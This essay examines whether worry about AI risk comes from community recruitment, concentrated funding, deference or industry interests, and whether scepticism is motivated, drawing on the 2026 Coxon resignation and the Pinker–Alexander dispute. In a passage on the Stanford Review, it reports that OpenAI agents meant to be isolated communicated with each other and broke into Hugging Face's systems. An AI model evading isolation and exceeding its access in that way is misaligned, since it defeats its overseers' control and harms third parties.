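Later critics often rely on *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, published in *First Monday*. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was setting up his own philanthropy. She had noticed a tightly knit group of people with these interests while a graduate student at Berkeley, and wanted to see how a lot of new money would affect it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes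 the study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

The announcement of Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, lists the four channels through which, according to the study, the community sustains itself: online community-building (web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues use an imagined computer science student to illustrate how these channels work together. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to spend her career on AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. When members like her move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's ideas with them.

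The study describes how the community recruits members and produces knowledge, but it does not measure how many members would have reached the same view without the community. Chemistry students also read assigned books, join laboratories, take career advice from chemists, and may win prizes from them. To tell whether the arguments or the community persuaded members, a researcher would need a comparison group, such as people who read the same arguments but never joined. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community closely and largely left out parallel ones, such as researchers in AI ethics.

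Their own paper also went through an unusual review. The editors of the special issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too general about the communities they described. The editors took this as pressure not to criticise, and they may have been right. But AI safety researchers defend their forums on similar grounds, so a reader who discounts one group's work because sympathetic colleagues reviewed it should discount the other's too.

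### People who already agree

The community recruits openly. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort), has for years encouraged talented young people to work on AI risk. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Metcalf describes a "funnel" into a single ideology, and says that non-profits from the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Members have noticed the circularity themselves. The forum post *Now What?* describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone doubles her impact by recruiting people like herself, and points out that if everybody did this, nobody would be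 left to do the research.

Recruitment of this kind can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 machine-learning researchers are very worried about AI risk. If half of the worried researchers and 1% of the rest move into AI safety, the new field has 250 worried members and 95 others. A poll would find that 72% of AI safety researchers are very worried, compared with 5% of the profession they came from, because worried researchers were more likely to move.

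The usual reply is that people outside the AI safety community are worried too. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has issued similar warnings since 2023. Hinton and Bengio entered the field for reasons other than fear of AI and spent decades trying to make it work, so recruitment by the AI safety community cannot explain their careers.

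But Hinton and Bengio may have got some of their arguments from the community, in which case their agreement is less independent than it looks. It is still informative, because someone with Hinton's knowledge could have found the arguments weak. Quoting only these two is also selective, since Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, rejects the warnings. Only surveys of the wider profession can show how typical Hinton and Bengio's views are.

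Another reply appeals to the community's record. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* is by a former skeptic who once thought that AI would amount to nothing and that a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 was absurdly early, but who now thinks the community was right about the pace of progress and, if anything, too cautious. A group held together only by shared enthusiasm would have had no particular reason to be right about this, so the record is some evidence against the claim. But it doesn't show that the community is right about the danger, because many people who want to build advanced AI also expected fast progress.

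### A small number of funders

Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Its main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), so most non-profits in the field depend on donors who already worry about AI. Coefficient has a large influence among independent organisations, but the $205 million does not measure its share of the whole field, because AI companies also employ many safety researchers.

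Personal ties make the funding look even more concentrated. METR, which tests the abilities of new AI models, has hired former Coefficient employees. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer says that its sources generally think people handle these ties in good faith, but that the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible and suggests that Coefficient tolerates at least some of it.

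Donors who worry about a problem pay for work on it, just as cancer charities pay for cancer research, so the funding could be a result of the belief rather than its cause. When Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, which had been making large grants, lost all its money at once. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why the study would still matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew. That counts against the idea that the concern existed mainly because Bankman-Fried was paying for it, but only weakly, because Open Philanthropy remained as a funder and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month.

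Funders can also affect a field's conclusions without changing anyone's opinion, by deciding which questions people study, as drug companies do when they choose which trials to run. A donor who pays for fifty studies of how AI might deceive its makers and none of how ordinary engineering might prevent it would get an alarming literature, even if all fifty were accurate. Nobody seems to have compared sponsored with independent studies in AI safety, as reviewers have for drugs, so the size of any effect is unknown. Some effective altruists already think their movement's spending is too narrow. *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* argues that the movement would do more good by spreading people and money over more causes, including the risk that humans use AI to seize power.

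The funders' incentives are also about to change. Manifund, a funding platform, recently ran an essay competition on how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". Its announcement of the winners, *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, calls the money that may come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI unprecedented. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, values the shares pledged to charity at well over $100 billion. Critics see this as more money for spreading alarm about AI. It could equally make the field less willing to raise concerns, because the new donors' wealth will depend on the success of the companies that the field is supposed to watch.

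### Deference and pressure to agree

Many prominent AI safety researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings persuaded them to join the field. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and inspired the rationalists, a community devoted to clear thinking that overlaps with the safety field. Their main forum is LessWrong, where readers vote on posts and the votes of established users count for more. *From Paperclips to Bombs* adds that moderators check every newcomer's first contribution for quality and fit with the site's standards. This keeps out a lot of bad writing, and presumably also some good writing by people who do not share the forum's assumptions.

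Members of the community have worried about deference for years, often in the language of information cascades. In 2022 Sam Clarke asked people on the Effective Altruism Forum to say whom they were deferring to when they gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI. An invented example shows why this matters. Sixty people estimate the risk from AI. Fifteen work it out for themselves. The other 45 copy one of three well-known researchers, 15 copying each. If all the original estimates are equally accurate and their errors independent, the variance of the average of all sixty is

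$$\frac{3 \times 15^2 + 15}{60^2}\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.19\,\sigma^2$$

which makes the sixty estimates worth about five independent ones. The fifteen people who thought for themselves would have done three times as well alone. But if the copiers had named their sources, a reader could have counted each source once and averaged eighteen independent estimates. Deference by itself did little harm here. The damage came from counting the copies as separate opinions.

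*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews FAR.AI conducted with researchers, tried to avoid deference to others by asking each researcher to answer from their own understanding. The request is sensible, but people cannot always tell where their opinions came from.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who belongs to the community, raised a different problem in his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that clever people had spent years producing and polishing arguments that AI would be catastrophic, while no comparable group had put the same effort into finding arguments against. If most of the available arguments are alarming, that is therefore partly because of who was working on them. Sempere also thought that social pressure and long chains of reasoning with vague concepts had made some people too confident. He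 still thought AI risk was important, but objected to treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

Sempere's point about arguments was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now, since AI companies and their investors have a strong incentive to pay for good counter-arguments. But a general reader's scepticism is not equivalent to years of specialised work, and it is unclear whether anyone has done that work yet.

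There is also direct testimony that disagreement can damage personal and professional relationships. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, published a paper criticising the methods used to study existential risk. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. The arguments were partly about whether funders from effective altruism would stop supporting them and their institutions. The risk of such losses encourages conformity. The paper did come out, and people in the community read and debated it, but nobody knows how many similar papers researchers have abandoned.

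The members disagree on many questions with the people they defer to, which one would not expect if deference explained most of the concern. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while other prominent researchers put the risk closer to 10%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal workings of models "misguided" and blamed its popularity on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers. Such disagreement shows that the community has several sources of opinion, though not necessarily many, and nearly all the people who disagree about the probability accept that AI risk is worth devoting a career to.

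### Forums and prizes in place of peer review

AI safety researchers give practical reasons for avoiding journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. The wider machine-learning field has largely moved to posting papers online before review, and overworked reviewers now sometimes have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Other reasons are less flattering. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers had given him for not publishing in the usual places. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write such papers.

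Researchers who study human language with computers complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they do not take part in mainstream conferences. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They think that confirmation bias and a close-knit group of researchers contributed to the failure of the ape studies. They observe that most claims about scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and who may over-interpret what they see. Summerfield's group takes the risk seriously and wants better experiments.

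Some of the field's work does receive outside review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveys a substantial body of peer-reviewed AI safety research, but much of this research concerns ordinary reliability, not human extinction, and the survey leaves out forum posts, where the more speculative arguments mostly appear. Peer review can also fail to correct shared bias, as the experiments on referees showed. When the community stays on its own forums, it mainly misses criticism from people with different priors, such as linguists who have seen a supposedly new method fail before.

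Prizes are an unusual case. Ahmed and colleagues treat them as a channel for spreading the community's ideas, and a prize for research on AI risk does attract people to the subject. But *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI, or that superforecasters chosen by an outside company found informative. A funder that wanted only agreement would be unlikely to invite people to examine its assumptions. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and a note on the announcement says that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy then planned a contest of its own. A funder that decides which criticism deserves a prize is still judging criticism of itself, so the outside panel was the more valuable part of the design.

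### What AI companies could gain

The charge against companies has two versions. In the marketing version, a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Transformer contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which denied that its products were harmful. AI executives warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone worse does.

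The regulatory-capture version of the claim is that AI companies encourage concern about risk to get rules that favor them. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, Erickson argues that Anthropic is spending heavily on chips before selling shares to the public, and wants Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before freely downloadable models catch up. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones often can't. Erickson also repeats a question from David Sacks and Vice-President JD Vance about why anyone who believes AI could end humanity would run an AI company.

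Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and is very worried about it, answers both versions of the claim in his newsletter thezvi. He writes that companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. A company that wanted to spread the message would let them speak. Transformer's interviews support his account of OpenAI. A former employee described a large policy, communications and legal staff that combed through research for unflattering implications, and another said that claims about the benefits of AI got through much more easily than claims about its dangers.

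The argument is good evidence against the crude version of the charge, in which companies welcome any frightening statement, but it works less well against Transformer's version. A company using fear as advertising would want executives to say "our technology is dangerous, but we are careful" and would stop employees from saying "our employer is reckless and has no plan", which is roughly what Mowshowitz describes. His evidence also comes mainly from former employees, who are more likely than those who stayed to have felt silenced.

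A stronger objection is that the concern predates the leading AI companies. Wiener wrote about it in 1960, and Yudkowsky's institute is older than any of these companies, so their marketing cannot have created the concern, although it may have spread it.

Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because a sincere company and a cynical one could ask for the same rule. A limit on how fast anyone may develop AI preserves the leading company's advantage, whether or not it believes AI is dangerous. It would help to know whether a company supports rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that OpenAI recently decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Withholding a finished product is an expensive way to advertise, but a company that had just suffered an embarrassing accident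 might also do it to avoid another.

### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

All of these charges came up at once in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people.

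Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo* reports that Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said concern tends to grow with seniority. If Marks is right, the worry does not come mainly from impressionable newcomers. But the most senior staff may be the most worried because of when they joined, since worried people founded Anthropic in 2021 and presumably hired others like themselves. The company replied that it had always been open about the benefits and the risks.

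Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the best-known counter-attack. In an essay for The Free Press, which Free Press Journal summarises, he blamed effective altruism for the panic and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He compared them with Bankman-Fried, who promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity before being convicted of stealing billions from his customers. On Fox News he called the belief a "doomsday cult" with "no rooting in a technical reality", which Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes with approval. As evidence, he noted that its prophecies go back to the early 2000s, before modern AI existed. This may suggest that the belief did not begin with observations of current systems. But if an existing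 creed took over the companies' researchers, that also undermines Erickson's charge that the companies invented the story to sell shares.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who has long worked on human-level AI himself, looks for a selection effect in Coxon's past. He argues that Coxon was a believer before he ever worked on a large language model, and that he chose his moment to leave the companies. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. Goertzel also mentions a scholarship from a foundation close to the movement, but concedes that the records no longer seem to be public.

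*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile in the Hindustan Times, supports part of this. Coxon read *Superintelligence* at school and spent time among London's rationalists. Other details fit Goertzel's story badly. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety, and a friend had tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining by arguing that it was dangerous. Someone who had joined to change the companies from within would more likely have worked on safety. The simplest reading is that he arrived already thinking that AI might be dangerous and became much more worried while he was there. He may not know himself how much of the change was due to what he saw and how much to the people he talked to.

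Goertzel says that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up pay is good evidence of sincerity, and Goertzel himself calls Coxon's fears heartfelt. It is much weaker evidence that the fears are correct, since people have given up more for false beliefs. Others left around the same time. Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind, Josh Engels had left DeepMind for METR three weeks earlier, and Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR. Robert O'Callahan gave up a job at Google working on faster AI chips. However, resignations are a one-sided sample. If 1% of 5,000 employees were desperate enough to quit, the public would hear fifty alarming farewells, while the other 4,950 would have no reason to announce that they were staying. The open letter of July 2026, in which nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked for stricter rules and a slower pace, is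 somewhat better evidence because employees could sign it without leaving their jobs.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation of the publicity by The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, found that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, that his account was less than a week old, and that allies in the AI safety community shared the post within 15 minutes. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how right-wing commentators then began to trace the funding of METR and similar groups. Coxon says he made the decision alone and then asked friends and members of the community for advice, so some planning of the announcement seems likely. Such planning is normal for anyone who wants attention, and it isn't evidence of why the planners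 hold their view. But it does mean the many voices the public heard that week were less independent of each other than they seemed.

The Stanford Review applied the same method to the main evidence for loss of control. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then published a 91-page investigation, and the Review listed its authors' past jobs and funders in effective altruism. The list is relevant because METR and Redwood are independent of OpenAI but not of the AI safety community, so their interpretation of the agents' motives deserves a check by someone outside that community. But OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed the break-in itself,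 and OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying it. That makes Sankar's remark about technical reality hard to defend, at least for the claim that AI systems can escape their makers' control. The break-in does not settle the much larger question of whether they could cause human extinction.

Critics on the left objected to the same people for nearly opposite reasons. Prospect complained that journalists had hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and had assumed that those who make the technology must know best. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, the press listens uncritically to anyone from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and ignores other critics or labels them "sceptics". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that rules based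 on a fantasy about the future would leave the companies' present power untouched. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the movement's philosophy suits the very rich because it can justify almost any fortune as a means to a better future.

Bender has a point about expertise, since building language models teaches people a lot about what the models can do but rather little about how governments, armies or markets would respond to them. That applies to reassuring engineers as much as to frightened ones. The left-wing and right-wing accounts are also difficult to combine, because the first holds that talk of extinction protects the technology companies and the second that it is a plot to hold American technology back. Either could be true of particular people, but critics fit the same network to opposite interests so easily that its existence alone seems to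 be weak evidence of whose interest it serves.

The editor of Talking Points Memo was more cautious. He finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism ("ERL", in his abbreviation) largely absurd, and it gives him pause that so many of the people predicting catastrophe come from that world. But he wrote that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

In the weeks that followed, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Three of the five witnesses came from the AI safety community: the president of METR, the head of Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now publishes forecasts of AI catastrophe. This fits Ahmed's account of the community's influence on policy, although few people outside the community and the AI companies have studied such incidents closely. Mowshowitz also reports that the Federal Trade Commission is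 investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Neither body depends on the community's funders, and both can demand internal documents. Executives' emails could show whether they are more frightened in private than in public, as Coxon claims, or less, as the marketing charge implies.

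## The claim that dismissal of AI risk is motivated

People who worry about AI have an equally unflattering explanation of people who don't. In their view, many researchers, executives and commentators dismiss the danger because they would rather it did not exist, or because taking it seriously would cost them money or respect. This explanation mixes at least five motives, which different people would have and which should show up in different ways:

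| Motive | Who might have it | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares in AI companies | Employees, investors, academics with company grants | People worry less after they take the money |
| Pride in one's field | AI researchers, and scholars whose theories left little room for today's AI | Those with the most invested change their minds last |
| Discomfort with a frightening conclusion | Almost anyone | People find more fault with an argument when it threatens them |
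| Fear of seeming unserious | People who depend on their colleagues' respect | More worry in private than in public |
| Dislike of those who raise the alarm | Political and professional opponents | People reject a claim from an AI safety group that they would accept from someone else |

Fear of seeming unserious would produce conformity, while the other motives would mostly work through motivated reasoning. Dislike of a group is harder to classify, because someone may have good reasons to distrust the group and give its claims less weight.

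### Turing and Russell on their colleagues

Alan Turing discussed people's motives for denying that machines could think in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed what is now called the Turing test. One of the nine objections he answered, which he named "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope and believe they are impossible. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affected most of those who considered the subject, because they like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do. He thought the objection did not need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

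Turing gave no evidence for this diagnosis beyond his own impression. But he answered the other objections with arguments, so his case for thinking machines does not depend on the diagnosis. He was also explaining only why people deny that machines could match them. People can also dismiss AI risk because they accept that machines will become smarter than us but expect them to be harmless.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, applied a similar diagnosis to his own colleagues in *Human Compatible* (2019). He sorted their responses to AI risk under headings that included denial and tribalism. His main example of denial was that AI researchers had begun telling the public that human-level AI would never happen, after decades of defending its possibility against philosophers. Russell compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and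 assures the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. Under tribalism, he complained that people had come to treat any mention of risk as an attack on AI. A Washington think tank had given a mock prize for Luddites to people who warned about AI, among whom Russell counted Turing and Bill Gates.

Russell knows the field from the inside, and a sudden, convenient change of position is a reasonable sign of motivated reasoning, but only if the same individuals changed. A large field always contains both optimists and pessimists about human-level AI, and the pessimists may have become more visible once journalists started asking about the danger.

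Russell also answers his colleagues' arguments directly, which is more useful because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on their motives. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

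### Money from technology companies

Money is the easiest of these motives to document. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how technology companies fund universities with how the tobacco industry once did. The tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and sought out research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

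To see how far technology companies' money reaches, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They recorded who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the count to include any financial tie, such as a graduate fellowship or an internship. The percentages cover only the professors whose CVs or websites gave enough information:

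| Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

They also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with such a tie.

These figures leave a good deal of room for error. It is unknown whether 118 of the 267 professors received direct funding, so the share who did could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Professors who wrote about ethics received direct funding no more often than others who worked on AI, which suggests that companies were paying for AI research in general rather than targeting potential critics. All four universities are also among the richest in the field.

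More importantly, the study counts who received money but doesn't measure what they went on to believe. Of the 33 ethics researchers, 32 had ties to a company, which leaves only one for comparison. Comparing the 19 who had direct funding with the 14 who did not would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 50 percentage points or more. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that companies set out to bias anyone. They point out that the tobacco industry's intentions became known only through lawsuits, although leaked documents show Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

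Their subject was also AI ethics, which covers matters such as fairness and privacy, not human extinction. No published study seems to have tested whether company money changes what researchers believe about extinction risk, in either direction. The charge against sceptics therefore seems as untested as the charge that philanthropists' money produces the worry.

Comparing company employees with academics would not settle whether dismissal is motivated either, because worried researchers may avoid AI companies in the first place. Researchers could learn more by surveying applicants to an AI company's fellowship about AI risk before and after the selection decision, and comparing those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed.

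Such a study might find the opposite of the expected effect, because it is not obvious which belief people with a financial stake in AI companies have an incentive to hold. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Talk of danger may even be profitable, as Prospect and other critics of the industry suspect. Anthropic has warned in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Still, owning shares in an AI company evidently does not stop people from saying that AI could be catastrophic.

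Financial interests are more visible in politics. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira links to a *New York Times* report that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had backed out of a second $25 million donation to an AI super PAC, a political fund that can accept unlimited donations. But a donor can want weaker regulation for many reasons, and may even want it while privately worried about AI risk.

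Many prominent sceptics have no obvious stake in AI companies. Emily Bender regularly criticises those companies, and Steven Pinker is a psychologist who writes about language and human progress. Even if money explains why some engineers are unconcerned about AI risk, it does not explain Bender's and Pinker's views.

### Fear, embarrassment and dislike

The discomfort Turing described is plausible, and Kunda's study of women who read about the dangers of caffeine shows how one could test for it. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI risk.

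Some people in the AI safety community argue that they would be delighted to conclude that advanced AI is safe to build, because many of them love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases. That counts in their favour. But after ten years of public warnings they also have a reputation to protect, and some may enjoy belonging to the few who saw the danger coming.

Fear of seeming unserious may have mattered more in the past, when talk of AI killing everyone sounded like the plot of a film. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, describes the wave of public warnings in autumn 2026 as a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding an opinion start to express it when others do, and each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. If Mowshowitz is right, many experts were already worried and kept quiet. But an information cascade, in which people become worried because they take others'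 warnings as evidence, would look much the same from outside. What people told friends or anonymous surveys before September 2026 could help distinguish the two.

Mowshowitz also writes that opponents now rely mainly on personal attacks against anyone connected with AI safety, hoping to turn the issue into a fight between political camps. Such attacks are easy to find. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, from a partisan newsletter, calls the proposed outside evaluators members of a "San Francisco AI safety gang" and accuses the large companies of wanting a cartel. Whether the companies want a cartel has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

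Hostility could still affect how people judge the evidence, since partisans in Kim's experiments were less open to unwelcome facts in hostile settings. But a few angry newsletters are weak evidence of why computer scientists or economists are sceptical. To find out, someone could show experts the same statement about AI risk attributed to different people, as Javdani and Chang did with economists.

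### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he called such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs and reduces a complex issue to two sides.

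Each man thought the other had made the dispute personal. Alexander complained on X that Pinker had said, or helped others to say, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, or can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, but said that criticizing an idea is not attacking the person who holds it.

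Pinker has also criticised how the community thinks. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused it of the "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a couple of assumptions and building a long chain of abstract reasoning, with one dubious assumption after another. The strength of this objection depends on how doubtful the individual assumptions are, and on whether people worried about AI have overlooked other routes to the same disaster. Five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely will all hold about 33% of the time, which is the top of Alexander's range and still a worrying risk. If each is only 50% likely, the figure falls to 3%.

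Pinker's main arguments are about the nature of intelligence. He thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. He also thinks that even a very clever system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He argues that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that although evolution gave humans both, an engineer can build intelligence without that desire. People who worry about AI often cite a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Pinker objects that this example assumes a machine that is brilliant in every way yet pursues a single goal without any sense.

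In his own open letter, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, regardless of philosophical disputes about the word. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. He also recalled a 2017 parody that "proved" no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. This is a strong answer to the claim that nobody can rank minds by intelligence, but it does not address the claim that an intelligent machine need not want power. The usual reply to the second claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a machine may seek them without any instinct for dominance.

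Alexander then said that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more intelligent, and that each new generation had proved him wrong. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", which implies that Pinker should have known better. A reader could easily go on to suspect that Pinker was protecting a position.

Pinker has a position to protect. In 1988 he and Alan Prince published a well-known critique of a neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Today's language models are also neural networks, and their success is awkward for anyone who spent decades emphasising what such networks cannot do. But an impartial scholar who had spent those decades the same way would also have had a low prior on language models and made the same wrong predictions. Three predictions that rest on one belief also do not count as three separate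 mistakes. And in 2023 Pinker wrote that he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially", which is a weaker claim than saying it would stop improving.

Pinker's later letter is more informative. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of the letter, reports that he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, but he still rejects the extinction scenarios. He had already argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, before language models did anything very impressive, that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate, so a critic would be wrong to call his current view a retreat to a new position.

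Ignorance could also explain the dismissal, and it requires no motive. Readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) admired Pinker's books but thought he was unfamiliar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. In that exchange, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter had all been more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Hofstadter, who had written about minds and machines since the 1970s, said publicly in 2023 that recent progress had overturned his beliefs and frightened him. A scholar with a great deal of pride at stake can therefore change his mind, though this does not explain why Pinker hasn't.

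Forecasters who worry about AI may soon be accused of motivated reasoning too. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a reply to Alexander published that November, Pinker (2026) noted that 2027 was only about six weeks away. Alexander had co-written the scenario "AI 2027". When it was published, its authors gave 2027 as the most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, though they had also said that their median dates were somewhat later. In the passage Pinker quotes, the machines do not kill everyone until mid-2030. If those dates pass without the predicted events, sceptics will be tempted to blame the forecasters' motives, but an honest person with a high prior would have made the same forecast.

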